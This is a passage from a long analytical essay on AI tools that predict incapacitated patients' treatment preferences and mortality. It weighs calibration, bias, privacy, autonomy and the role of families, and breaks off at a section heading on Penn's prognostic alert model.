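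How to weigh the errors is partly an ethical question. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, argues that wrongly recommending a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order is worse than wrongly recommending treatment, because it can irreversibly deny life-sustaining treatment, whereas clinicians or relatives can still review a decision to treat. This is a good reason for caution, but unwanted treatment also does harm, and someone who dreads surviving with severe brain damage might consider it the worse error. The weight of five in the example would be wrong for that person, so developers should not use the same weighting for every patient.

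A probability is more useful than a yes or no because the people deciding can apply their own judgment of how bad each kind of error would be. The probabilities must be calibrated, so that if a model assigns a 70% chance of wanting CPR to a large group of patients, about 70% of them do want it. If *p* is the probability that the patient wants CPR, and wrongly withholding it is *c* times as bad as wrongly providing it, then withholding has the lower expected harm only when *p* is below 1 ÷ (1 + *c*).

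If wrongly withholding CPR is as bad as wrongly providing it, the threshold for providing it is a 50% chance that the patient would want it. If wrongly withholding it is five times as bad, the threshold falls to about 17%. A patient with a 40% chance of wanting CPR should then receive it, even though a model designed for accuracy would predict "no". Poor calibration can reverse the decision. Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 10% chance of wanting CPR. If ten of them want it, withholding it from all 100 causes 50 units of harm and providing it to all of them causes 90. If 30 want it, withholding it causes 150 units and providing it causes 70.

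Besides being well calibrated, a useful model has to separate patients, giving high probabilities to many who want treatment and low ones to many who don't. A model that assigned 60% to everyone in the example would be perfectly calibrated, but doctors would learn nothing from it about any individual. An estimate of 55%, however well calibrated, wouldn't settle the question for the husband and daughter.

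A predicted preference may also be too general for the decision at hand. Robert Truog, a bioethicist who co-wrote an editorial on this research, told Belanger that whether a patient would want CPR nearly always depends on the circumstances, and that his own choice might depend on his prognosis, the cost and what his children thought. In *Patient preference predictors revisited*, Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) say this kind of mismatch is why no hospital had adopted a predictor in the 18 years since researchers first proposed one. They think developers have been imitating advance directives, building tools that produce a few general preferences and ignore the setting, the time available and the people involved.

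Their example is intensive care for severe brain injury, which is also this woman's situation. Her doctors need to know what degree of recovery she would have found acceptable, and whether she would have agreed to another week on the ventilator to find out if she could recover that far. The Swiss models were not built to predict either answer.

### Predicting from the patient's own words

The P4, which Earp and colleagues proposed, would try to answer questions like these from data about the individual. They list several possible sources:

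- her own writing, such as emails, blog posts and social media, perhaps with transcripts of conversations with doctors and records of earlier treatment decisions
- her answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, collected while she had capacity
- her choices in experiments, possibly designed as games, that make people trade one value against another
- answers from relatives and friends about what she would want, probably collected after she lost capacity

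Developers would then fine-tune a language model on this material, which means training an existing model further so that its output reflects the new text. They could give medical questionnaires more influence than, say, shopping history by training the model on them more times. Earp and colleagues also suggest starting from a model already trained on population surveys, which would combine their proposal with Rid and Wendler's. Developers would leave out any material the patient had asked them to exclude, such as ten-year-old posts that no longer reflected her views.

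A clinician or relative would describe the situation to the P4 and ask what the patient would choose. The P4 is also meant to predict how she would want the decision made, including how far to involve her family, and how certain she would be. Earp and colleagues expect it to handle unusual patients better than a survey model, because its predictions would not depend on a patient resembling other people. They also hope it would apply a patient's general values to situations that no questionnaire had covered.

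When Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues made the proposal, they knew of no published attempt to infer medical preferences with language models and relied on other evidence, such as successful predictions of film ratings. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they report that they are working on a detailed prototype but have not completed and formally tested it. They cite the Swiss study as encouraging, though it used survey data and other machine-learning methods. They also cite a study in which a language model used interviews to predict people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy, close to the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later.

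Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that the interview study supports the P4. The study's researchers put each transcript directly into the model's prompt instead of fine-tuning the model, but years of a patient's emails and posts would probably be too long for a prompt. Fine-tuning teaches a model which words the patient tends to use, so the model may learn her style without learning her medical preferences.

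She argues that the P4 has a problem whether or not the patient's messages contain evidence about the decision. If they do, the family would do better to read that evidence directly, because fine-tuning strips away the date, the recipient and whether the patient was joking. If they don't, the model will still produce an answer, filling the gap with patterns from the general population. It may do this in something like the patient's own voice, and the family would have no way to tell that the answer came from those patterns.

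Marchegiani would instead build a "patient preference retriever". This software would convert passages from the patient's messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then find the passages closest in meaning to the decision. It would show them word for word, with the date, source and context, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The family and doctors would interpret them. For this woman, the retriever might find a message to a friend about her own mother's last months on a ventilator, or it might show the family that it found nothing.

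Many small choices can reveal a pattern that no single statement shows. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested ways to predict how individuals would allocate kidneys between patients. Showing language models 20 of a person's earlier decisions brought little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions did substantially better, reaching 82% accuracy in one version of the task and 76% in another. The earlier decisions therefore contained useful information that the language models failed to extract from their prompts.

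Those earlier decisions closely resembled the ones the network had to predict, whereas a patient's emails and purchases rarely resemble decisions about end-of-life care. To provide similar data, she would have to work through many care scenarios in advance, when she could also write a directive. Language models given personal data have also done less well in other research than the interview study suggests. In one consumer-choice experiment in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models built to imitate particular people predicted their choices correctly less than 60% of the time.

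The planning agent that Sim and colleagues tested in Singapore matched 75% of participants' original choices. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* presents the agent as an early P4 prototype and reports 86.7% agreement, but that figure includes participants who changed their answer after seeing its recommendation. The higher figure can mislead because a recommendation can't persuade an unconscious patient, so the 75% match with original choices is the relevant measure.

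Calibration would be especially difficult for a P4. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can sound equally confident whether or not it has good evidence, and want developers to deal with this before anyone uses a P4 in care. Critics add that irrelevant changes to a question, such as making it more polite, can change a model's answer. Earp and colleagues suggest asking the question in many different ways and combining the answers, which might help. If the answers still varied, the family should see how much.

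### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

A model can be accurate on average and still fail particular groups. Ahmad points out that medical records often contain less information about the preferences of marginalised patients, and that models trained on a whole population may underrepresent minority values. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have DNR orders, partly because of historical mistrust and partly because of real differences in what people want. A model trained on the records can't distinguish between these causes in a given patient's case.

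A model can look perfectly calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about a minority group. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% chance of wanting resuscitation, and that 100 of them do want it. The majority group has 900 patients, of whom 45 want resuscitation, and the minority group has 100, of whom 55 do. Under the 17% threshold from the earlier example, doctors would withhold CPR from everyone, which would go against the wishes of 5% of the majority group and 55% of the minority group.

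Developers could check calibration separately for each group, but the standard rules for making a model fair can also cause problems. Demographic parity requires the model to recommend DNR orders at the same rate for every group. Applied to the American records, it could mean recommending more DNR orders for Black patients, including some who want resuscitation. Equalised odds requires equal error rates across groups. Ahmad objects that this treats the two kinds of error too much alike, and suggests penalising wrongful DNR recommendations more heavily during training. Equalising error rates also requires knowing what patients in each group wanted, which is often impossible.

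Personal data would make predictions less reliant on group averages, but people leave very different amounts of it. A patient who rarely writes online, or who writes in a language the model handles poorly, would get a prediction that depends more on the general population. The model could also rely on values a patient has since abandoned, which Ahmad calls the "frozen self" error. He gives Belanger the example of a pregnant woman whose old records indicate that she would not want a ventilator. A partner who knew her current views could correct the record, but a patient with no close relatives would have nobody to do so.

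Some surrogates in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* shared these worries, fearing that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care or that the predictions might be biased against minority groups. Surrogates don't serve every group equally well either. *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites a study of African-American dialysis patients who agreed with their surrogates on the goals of end-of-life care only 35% of the time. A fair test would therefore compare the predictor with surrogates within each group, because the software might most help the patients whom surrogates serve worst, or it might fail them too.

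### When nobody can check the answer

Predictions of what an incapacitated patient would have chosen are hard to check. If a predictor concludes that a patient would refuse treatment, and she dies after doctors withdraw it, nobody can ask her whether the prediction was right. Earp and colleagues accept that this problem affects every method of prediction, including a husband's judgment. Often there is no record of what the patient wanted, and she can't answer now. Even if she recovers, the illness may have changed her view.

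Ahmad told Belanger that in Harborview's planned test, he can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later says whether it was correct. Moin objects that patients who have recovered may not accurately report what they would have said beforehand, since some change their minds after learning what treatment is like. The test also excludes patients who die. If doctors acted on the predictions, the data would miss the most serious mistakes, because a patient who died after wrongly losing life-sustaining treatment could not report the error. The model could then appear more accurate than it is.

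Moin also points out that hospitals would most want a predictor for patients with no family or friends to speak for them. These patients are the least likely to have anyone who could say that a prediction sounded wrong. Good results among people with attentive relatives would be weak evidence that the predictor works for patients who have no one.

Unstable preferences limit even an ideal predictor. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A model can match what a patient said last year and still be wrong about what she would say today. Sean Morrison, a palliative care doctor who co-wrote the editorial with Truog, told Belanger that people's hypothetical decisions do not correlate with the ones they make in real time, and that better prediction can't fix this. If he is right, the tests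 in which surrogates score 68% and the Swiss models 70.6% don't measure what doctors need to know.

Earp and colleagues reply that families and doctors must decide anyway, so it makes sense to compare the available methods as fairly as possible. They would ask people with capacity about detailed scenarios and test whether surrogates or software better predicted the answers. They would also study people close to losing capacity. They would give the predictor only earlier data and compare its output with what the patients said shortly before losing capacity and, where possible, after recovery.

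That second test would come closer to a real decision than a survey of healthy people. Researchers could run it among patients awaiting high-risk heart surgery, for example, because some of them will spend time unconscious afterwards. But those patients know the danger in advance and have usually had time to think about it. The woman on the ventilator collapsed at home without warning, so even good results from them might not apply to her.

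## Whether a correct prediction respects the patient's autonomy

Suppose that developers have solved the accuracy problem, and a preference predictor correctly reports that the woman on the ventilator would have refused further treatment. Her daughter may think that this settles the matter. Her husband may feel that a program being right about his wife is not the same as his wife deciding. The daughter's position rests on a short argument:

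1. To respect a patient who lacks capacity is to make the decision she would have made.
2. A predictor identifies that decision more reliably than a surrogate can.
3. Its prediction should therefore carry weight in the decision.

"Carry weight" could mean anything from informing a family discussion to overruling the family, so people who accept the argument can still disagree about what a hospital should do. Critics have challenged every step of the argument, and many of their objections would apply even if the predictions were always correct.

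### Whether matching her choice is enough

*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German anaesthesiologists and internists, separates two ideas of autonomy. If autonomy is sovereignty, a patient exercises it by understanding her options, weighing them and deciding for herself. An unconscious woman can't do this, and neither a predictor nor her husband can give her the ability. If autonomy is authenticity, her treatment should fit her own preferences, so a correct prediction helps. Sovereignty is a reason to prefer a surrogate to software only if the patient chose the surrogate, because that appointment was her own decision, and this woman appointed nobody.

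The bioethicist Marco Annoni argues, as Marchegiani reports, that identifying a patient's preferences correctly isn't enough, because she must have expressed them through a specific act of self-determination. Signing a directive meets this condition in a way that liking a friend's post about a hospice does not. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, agree that autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, but they think respect for it comes in degrees. On this view, a prediction can be better than nothing, although even an accurate one ranks below a directive.

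Other critics think respect for a person's autonomy depends on the person's own reasons. The philosopher Stephen John imagines Jane, an elderly woman and lifelong observant Catholic. A statistical model might use both her age and her religion to predict her choice, although Jane regards only her religion as a reason for it. Defenders of these models answer that John has confused reasons with evidence. If people born in the American Midwest refuse aggressive treatment more often, a patient's birthplace is evidence of what she wants, but nobody has to treat it as a reason to withhold care.

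The defenders add a case in which a patient did not want her birthplace to influence decisions about her. The model has a 75% chance of matching her choice if it uses her birthplace and a 55% chance if it doesn't. They think using it would better serve her autonomy, because the treatment, unlike the surrogate's method, becomes part of her life. In their view, ignoring it would respect a separate wish about how other people decide. This seems too sharp a distinction, because a patient who tells others to ignore her birthplace has made a decision about her own care while she had capacity, and so has plainly exercised her sovereignty.

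They also imagine a game show that pays a million dollars if your spouse correctly guesses all your treatment preferences. Most people would want the spouse to use whatever method worked best. But the show rewards only correct answers, so the example assumes that only accuracy matters, which is the point in dispute. Patients can also care how others work out what they want. Mainz (2022) bases a new objection on such preferences in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*. He presents it as a reason against using a predictor, though perhaps not a sufficient one.

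Earp and colleagues doubt that a family needs to know the patient's reasons. If Grandpa would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of recovering his full faculties, his family can respect that without knowing why, as long as his circumstances stay the same. But if his reason was to avoid burdening his wife, and she has since died, the family needs to know that reason to tell whether the refusal still applies.

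Another critic, Schwan, asks whether a correct P4 prediction would be the choice a patient would actually make or the choice that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues favor the choice that fits her values. If a patient's morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse an intravenous drug, they would still give it to her once she lacked capacity. That seems humane, but it weakens the claim that the decision is hers, since a patient with capacity may refuse treatment out of fear. It also requires someone to judge which of her choices expressed her values and which expressed only her fears. Tests that compare predictions with people's stated choices can't show whether a model distinguishes the two well.

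### The contented patient with dementia

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. She painted the same simple picture every day and enjoyed her peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Dworkin asked readers to imagine that, while she still had capacity, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. If she then caught pneumonia, her doctors would have to choose between following the document and treating a woman who seemed happy.

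Dworkin thought the document should be followed. He distinguished experiential interests, such as the pleasure of painting, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. He thought autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Margo can no longer do this, so in his view the decision she made when she was able to do so still has authority, a principle he called precedent autonomy. Treating her might give her more pleasant days, but her life would then end in a way she had judged to be bad for it.

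The law professor Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that this gives too much power to someone who had never lived with dementia. People write directives with little idea of what the condition will be like for them, and by the time they find out they can't revise the document. Many don't think of their lives as stories that need a fitting end. Dresser also questioned whether Margo is still the same person in the sense required for the earlier decision to bind her. Even if she is, Dresser thought society may protect the real enjoyment she has now.

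Dworkin's view is more convincing when the earlier decision was informed and the person had held to it for years, and Dresser's when the patient is visibly enjoying life and treatment is easy, as with antibiotics. A preference predictor can't resolve their disagreement, because its designers have already decided which wishes it should predict. Earp and colleagues want a P4 to estimate the preferences a patient held when she was last autonomous, which is the information Dworkin needs. They say staff should also ask about her current attitudes, which may be clues to her earlier preferences or deserve consideration in their own right.

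Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) argue in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* that a person's earlier wishes should keep their authority because people have a stake in their own future and hope others will respect their wishes if they lose capacity. They add that this holds only if the person has not changed too much in the meantime, and severe brain damage could change someone that much.

While the woman on the ventilator is unconscious, she has no present wishes to weigh against the prediction. If she wakes with severe brain damage and smiles whenever her daughter visits, the prediction should count for less, even though it is still correct about what she would have wanted before the brain damage. English law allows for this because it takes account of both past and present wishes.

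### How often wishes change

Patients can change their minds without developing dementia. *The stability of treatment preferences among patients* followed 104 people with advanced cancer for up to three months, asking whether they preferred life-prolonging care or comfort care. After one month, 81% gave the same answer as before. Over the whole period, 32% changed their answer at least once, in no consistent direction. This fits the earlier estimate that about 30% of patients' end-of-life preferences are unstable.

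That figure may be too low for patients whom researchers question repeatedly. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies covering 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed a goal or preference. In the 15 studies they rated as good quality, the share of patients who changed rose by about seven percentage points with each additional assessment. Earlier reviews had found preferences fairly stable, but they relied on studies with only two assessments, a short time apart.

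Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because each additional interview gives patients another chance to change their answers. If each patient has a 10% chance of changing her answer each time she is asked again, 10% will have changed after two interviews and 47% will have changed at least once after seven. Some will have changed back, and others may have misunderstood a question or been undecided throughout. The share who ever change is therefore larger than the share whose last recorded answer would be wrong on a given day. Neither figure applies directly to the woman on the ventilator, because the review excluded acute illness and people from the general population.

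The reasons patients change their preferences matter as much as how often they do. Murali and colleagues link changes to health, emotional state and understanding of the prognosis. In one of the studies, patients with an inaccurate understanding were more likely to move towards aggressive care. If a patient changes her mind after learning that her illness is incurable, her later preference deserves more respect than her earlier one, but this is less clear if she changes it during a bad night. A predictor that treated every change as noise would not distinguish between these cases.

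Murali and colleagues conclude that care planning should prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes, because repeated planning conversations did not clearly make preferences more stable. An unconscious patient can't take part in that decision, but her family can. Earp and colleagues point out that a P4 could use data from her last few weeks, while a directive might be years old. The newer data would help if she had recently changed her mind and written about it, but not if only the illness itself would have changed her mind.

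Wilkinson and colleagues describe a "digital life model" that would try to predict such changes by combining a person's current values with evidence of how similar people responded to similar events and how those people had expected to respond. Its proponents suggest testing it first on less serious matters, such as reactions to exam results or job outcomes. Even if it worked, someone would still have to decide whether the patient's present values or her likely future ones should guide her care. So in the first step of the daughter's argument, "the decision she would have made" may not refer to a single decision until someone specifies when she would have made it and with what information.

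### Correlations and online selves

The claim that a predictor is a better guide to the patient's wishes than her family faces a different kind of objection, about the evidence the predictor uses. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compares survey-based predictors with a puzzle from law. A blue bus has killed a man, and one company owns 99% of the blue buses in town. Many legal scholars think a court should not hold the company liable on that fact alone, although it makes the company's responsibility very likely. Similarly, Sharadin worries that predicting a patient's choice from her demographic group treats her as if she could not form her own view.

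Defenders reply that predicting a choice does not mean anything forced it. They also want the model to use every available predictor, including evidence about the individual patient, and want the family to be able to object. The legal analogy would then count only against a strong default that overrides what relatives know. And courts demand good evidence because they presume the defendant is not liable, whereas in many treatment decisions nobody knows which option is better and there is no presumption to overcome.

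This last reply fits the woman on the ventilator less well. She is already receiving treatment, and UK doctors start from a presumption in favour of prolonging life. A correlation might reasonably help doctors choose between two equally good drugs, but stopping her ventilator should require evidence about her. The reply is more persuasive for patients with no relatives or recorded wishes, for whom the alternative to statistics may be a stranger's guess.

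The P4 would use individual data, which critics distrust for other reasons. Several of them, in comments that Earp and colleagues collect, point out that people post a curated version of themselves on social media and may keep quiet about views that friends would judge harshly. The ethics committee of Italy's society for anaesthesia and intensive care adds, in its position paper *Artificial intelligence in end-of-life decision-making processes* (Furlan, Zamperetti and colleagues, 2026), that the platforms' algorithms drive some of what people do online. The committee also fears that software could give too little weight to the one conversation in which a patient made a clear request, because that conversation differed from all the others.

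Earp and colleagues reply that some people express themselves more honestly online than in person, especially those who find it hard to open up face to face. People who say they can show their true selves on Facebook also tend to post more often and more personally, so software might be able to identify whose posts are more revealing. This is speculative, and frank posts about a person's love life are weak evidence of their views on ventilation. Their better reply is that conversations with doctors and relatives about future care can be just as guarded, since people may play up religious or family values to make a good impression. Relatives who heard only what was said to make that impression would have the same problem as the software.

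### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani sets two conditions for a P4. Its answer must match what the patient would have chosen, and it must rest on evidence of the patient's own values, which is supposed to be its advantage over a survey-based model. By evidence she means something strong, such as a statement about treatment or a religious commitment that bears on the decision. She therefore argues that if such evidence exists, the family should read it directly, which makes the P4 unnecessary and suboptimal. If it doesn't exist, the P4 can only guess, so it is unhelpful and potentially misleading.

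Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, Alice had discussed a right-to-die case with a close friend a month earlier and written that she could think of nothing worse than being in this condition. The P4 correctly predicts that she would refuse life support, but her family learns more from the conversation than from the prediction. In another version, her data contain nothing relevant, but the P4 still predicts that she would want to stay on life support.

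Marchegiani considers a third version the most realistic. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that taught it was a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people. She recently confided doubts to a friend but kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared judgment. The old statements far outnumber the new ones, so the P4 would probably reproduce them. Training it more heavily on recent or private messages would not help, because Alice was expressing both views privately at about the same time.

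This third version is the most damaging to the P4, because the model's predictions could be personalized and confident but still wrong. But it is a prediction about how such a model would behave, and nobody has tested it on a working P4. Responding to a related worry, Earp and colleagues say that developers can adjust how strongly a model reflects personal data compared with its original training. That could reduce the model's reliance on the general population, but it wouldn't determine which of Alice's two views the model should follow.

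The dilemma is less successful as a proof that no P4 could be useful, because it leaves out evidence that is weak in any one message but strong when combined, such as hundreds of remarks about independence, risk and hospitals. Marchegiani could answer that a pattern is not an expressed value. But husbands and daughters constantly rely on such impressions, and few people think this disrespects the patient.

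A P4's usefulness without personal evidence also depends on what autonomy requires. Anyone who thinks that matching the patient's choice is enough to respect autonomy could accept a correct answer based on population patterns, as long as the family knew where it came from. That is hard to know because researchers have no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's answer to particular messages. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that supports its prediction by citing an email in which the patient said he would never want to be kept alive after a stroke like his friend's father's. To be trustworthy, the P4 would have to find the real email, as Marchegiani's retriever does.

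The retriever is the better tool when a relevant statement exists, but it still involves some guesswork. Marchegiani's sample output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor among the signs that she might not have wanted life-sustaining treatment, and "My faith is a big part of who I am" among the signs that she might. Neither is about life support. Sorting them this way relies on assumptions about what organ donors and religious people usually want, which is the kind of inference the retriever should avoid. It could leave such passages unsorted or omit them.

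### Who gets to read her messages

Marchegiani acknowledges that quoting messages word for word makes the retriever more intrusive than a P4. A search for Alice's views on life support might reveal an affair, her sexual orientation or her religious doubts to relatives she had hidden them from. Her friend, who never agreed to let Alice's family read their conversation, also loses privacy.

Earp and colleagues would prefer that patients consent to each source of data in advance. Failing that, a surrogate could consent, or developers could use only public material such as blog posts. Hospitals could also run an open model on their own computers, so personal data would not have to leave the building. This protects the patient from technology companies but not from her family. If the woman's husband consented on her behalf, he might be opening messages she had deliberately kept from him.

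Marchegiani suggests having an impartial person, under a duty of confidentiality, review the results before the family sees them. This seems the most practical safeguard, because a reviewer could pass on a remark about ventilators and leave out unrelated private information, such as an affair. The hospital would still need rules about who else may see the data and when to delete the patient's model.

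Furlan and colleagues doubt that health systems can currently secure recordings of patients' conversations with doctors, and they fear that patients who know they are being recorded will censor themselves. Earp and colleagues answer that doctors would record only with explicit consent and could use other data if a patient refused. But a patient who consents may still hold back, so recording could make her less frank about the wishes it is meant to preserve.

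### What happens to the family's role

Even a correct, well-supported prediction might do harm by pushing the family aside. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reviews the arguments in 16 publications, including the objection that predictors could strengthen doctors' authority at the expense of relatives. Rahimzadeh worries that relatives who disagree with the software will feel they have to prove it wrong. Furlan and colleagues ask which account should prevail if the software's description of a patient differs sharply from her family's. Being told that they misjudged her could add to the family's suffering.

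Dialogue may suffer too. Furlan and colleagues cite a 2017 Italian law that counts the time doctors spend communicating with patients as time spent on care. They fear that doctors who already have too little time and training for these conversations will leave them to an algorithm. In the woman's family, the husband might learn why his daughter is so sure by talking with her, and seeing the algorithm's percentage could end that conversation early.

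Some philosophers go further and say that the family has its own right to decide, whatever the patient wanted. This is hard to accept as a general rule. If a 30-year-old were temporarily unconscious after a car accident and short-term treatment would give him another 50 good years, nobody would let his relatives refuse it because of their own preferences. Families have a stronger claim when the patient wanted them to decide.

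Earp and colleagues would make the P4 optional and keep humans responsible for the decision. Relatives who did not want to justify themselves against a prediction could decline to see it, unless the patient was known to have wanted it used. They also argue that disagreeing with the prediction could be useful. A husband who had to explain why the P4 was wrong might recall something important about his wife, or realise that he was expressing his own wish not to lose her. A prediction might also support an adult child who had always deferred to a domineering parent and now had to decide for them.

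An optional tool works best when the family agrees. Here the daughter might ask for a prediction and the husband might refuse to look at it, which could make him seem afraid of the answer. The hospital would need to decide in advance who may request a prediction and who sees the result.

The patient may have had her own view about whether a predictor should be used. Refolo and colleagues describe a survey in which 1,169 people imagined losing capacity after a car accident. About 79% wanted a predictor to play some part in the decision, and 15% did not. More than half of all respondents wanted their families to receive the prediction, 18% wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected, and 7% wanted doctors to follow it even then. Respondents were considering a hypothetical tool that would make surrogates more accurate, so the results don't show that people would accept any particular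 product.

They do suggest that no single rule would respect everyone. Letting a relative overrule the software would go against the wishes of someone in the 7%, and even showing the family a correct prediction could go against the wishes of someone in the 15%. *Sovereignty, authenticity and the patient preference predictor* calls for restrictions and safeguards where a predictor might threaten autonomy. One obvious safeguard is to ask people in advance whether they want decisions to draw on a predictor, their family or both. Many people would never answer, just as many never complete a directive, but the question is much shorter. For those who haven't answered, giving the family the prediction as one piece of evidence is the most defensible starting point, since it was the most popular option and leaves the relatives free to disagree.

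### Predictions about best interests

Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, give a different reply to the objection that predictors rely on impersonal information. They accept a very strong version of it for the sake of argument, but say predictions could still make decisions about a patient's best interests faster, more accurate and more consistent. They think the benefit could be substantial because doctors in intensive care often have to decide on the basis of best interests. They also see these decisions as a relatively uncontroversial setting in which to develop the technology and find out how well it works.

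The appeal of this idea is clearest when nobody knows anything about the patient's values. On one common account, which Funer and Hempeler describe, the best-interests standard then depends on what a reasonable person would prefer in the circumstances. Information about other people is relevant to that, even if it doesn't reveal the patient's own reasons. For example, a model might estimate how often people like her accept another week of ventilation when the chance of recovery is uncertain. Doctors could treat this as evidence about a typical person's interests and set it aside if they learned something about her own values.

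Calling this use uncontroversial may be optimistic when the decision is whether to stop a ventilator. The gap between hypothetical and real choices would still matter, and Furlan and colleagues note that it is particularly common for health states people regard as "worse than death". A model trained on healthy people's answers could therefore underestimate how much a disabled patient would value her life. Greater consistency would then mean that every hospital using the model made the same mistake. Developers could reduce this risk by including answers from people who live with the condition, but the data would still leave out those who can no longer communicate.

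For the woman in London, the two uses are less distinct than the philosophical debate suggests, because her wishes are part of her best interests. Her doctor could consider both what she would probably have chosen and what usually benefits patients in her condition, but would need to keep them separate. If a model combined them into one score, the doctor couldn't tell whether the score reflected her likely values or other people's.

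### Children and their future selves

Young children have never had settled preferences about medical treatment, so software has no earlier autonomous decision to reconstruct. Wilkinson and colleagues ask whether it could instead predict what a child will want as an adult. They call this hypothetical tool a paediatric personalised patient preference predictor, or P5.

Their main example is Hannah, a 12-year-old with heart failure caused by treatment for leukaemia. Doctors recommend a transplant and expect her to die within months without one, but she wants to go home with palliative care and insists she won't change her mind. The case is based on Hannah Jones, a British girl whose refusal drew wide attention in 2008. She later accepted a transplant, and at 18 she said she was glad she had changed her mind.

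A P5 would not necessarily have justified operating on her sooner, because being glad afterwards that someone made a decision is different from being willing to make it oneself. Doctors had allowed her to refuse, and Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that this may have given her room to reconsider. If the doctors had forced the operation on her, she might have remained opposed to it. A prediction of what she will want can therefore depend on what the adults do now.

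Some choices may strengthen the preference behind them, as when a teenager builds an identity around a decision. Others may lead to regret whichever option the patient chooses. The evidence is also lopsided, because a child who dies after refusing treatment cannot later say whether she still endorses that refusal. If developers trained a P5 only on survivors' views, the data would include many people who were glad to have had treatment but leave out everyone who had died without it.

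Wilkinson and colleagues also deny that a child's future self has the kind of authority over her present care that an adult's earlier self may have over her later care. The future Hannah does not yet exist, and whether she ever does may depend on the decision. It is also unclear which future Hannah should count, since she might see the transplant differently at 18, at 40 and near the end of her life. They conclude that predicted preferences should be considered when assessing the child's best interests, as evidence of what she is likely to endorse or regret.

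Accuracy is harder to interpret for a child like Hannah than for an adult. For an adult, a P4 that was right 80% of the time would have an advantage over surrogates who were right less often, because both would be trying to predict what the patient would want. Hannah's parents and doctors are trying to do what is best for her, so an 80% accurate forecast of her adult opinion is not directly comparable with their judgment. Her adult opinion could also be wrong. She might, for example, endorse a useless remedy for cancer.

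How useful a P5 would be depends on the child. Wilkinson and colleagues expect its predictions to be too uncertain for very young children. They think it would probably be inappropriate for children who will never have capacity, because there will be no autonomous adult whose preferences it could predict. They see the most promise in adolescents who have partial capacity now but should gain full capacity later. If a young person already has full capacity, doctors who accept that adults have a right to make their own mistakes may have to respect her refusal even if they are certain that she will regret it. They could still show her the prediction and ask what she thinks of it.

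## Predicting death in order to prompt a conversation

Asking a patient what she wants is easier than working it out after she has lost capacity, but doctors often ask too late or never. One reason is that they misjudge how long patients have to live. *Prospective validation of a machine learning algorithm to predict short-term mortality* (Manz, Chivers and colleagues) reports that oncologists correctly identify only 35% of the cancer patients who will die within six months. Some hospitals therefore use a prognostic model to find patients at high risk of dying soon and remind their doctors to hold a serious illness conversation, a structured talk about how the patient understands her illness, what matters most to her, and what care she would want.

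### From a health record to an alert

The best-documented model comes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system (Penn). In *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Manz and colleagues (2019) started with the records of 26,525 people who had visited Penn's cancer clinics in 2016, 4% of whom died within 180 days. They turned each record into 559 variables, such as the patient's age, latest albumin level (a blood protein often low in serious illness), and how many times a code for metastatic cancer had recently appeared. They trained the software on 70% of the patients and tested it on the rest.

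The version Penn went on to use builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and combines them into a probability of death within 180 days. A much simpler statistical model with 34 variables ranked patients by risk almost as well. Both models lacked some of the facts an oncologist would look at first, such as cancer stage and how active the patient still was.

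Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher scores to patients who die than to patients who survive. Researchers usually measure it with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Physician's Weekly reports that Penn's model had an AUC of 0.89 when it ran on 24,582 new patients without showing clinicians its predictions, with AUCs ranging from 0.74 for brain cancers to 0.96 for breast cancer.

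A model that discriminates well can still be poorly calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks don't match the actual death rates. Halving every patient's predicted risk would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order. Penn's model was well calibrated for risks up to 10% but overestimated higher ones, so a doctor could trust its ranking of the sickest patients more than their predicted risks.

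Accuracy is as limited a measure here as it is for preference predictors. The models in the 2019 study were correct for about 95% to 96% of patients, but predicting that every patient would survive would have been about as accurate. A more useful measure is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who die within the period.

The hospital has to choose how high a patient's predicted probability of death must be to trigger an alert. With the threshold at 40%, Penn's model flagged 2.5% of new patients. About 45% of those patients died within 180 days, compared with 3% of the others, which implies that the model flagged only about 27% of the patients who died in that period. Penn lowered the threshold to 10% for its trials of prompted conversations.

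### Counting true and false alerts

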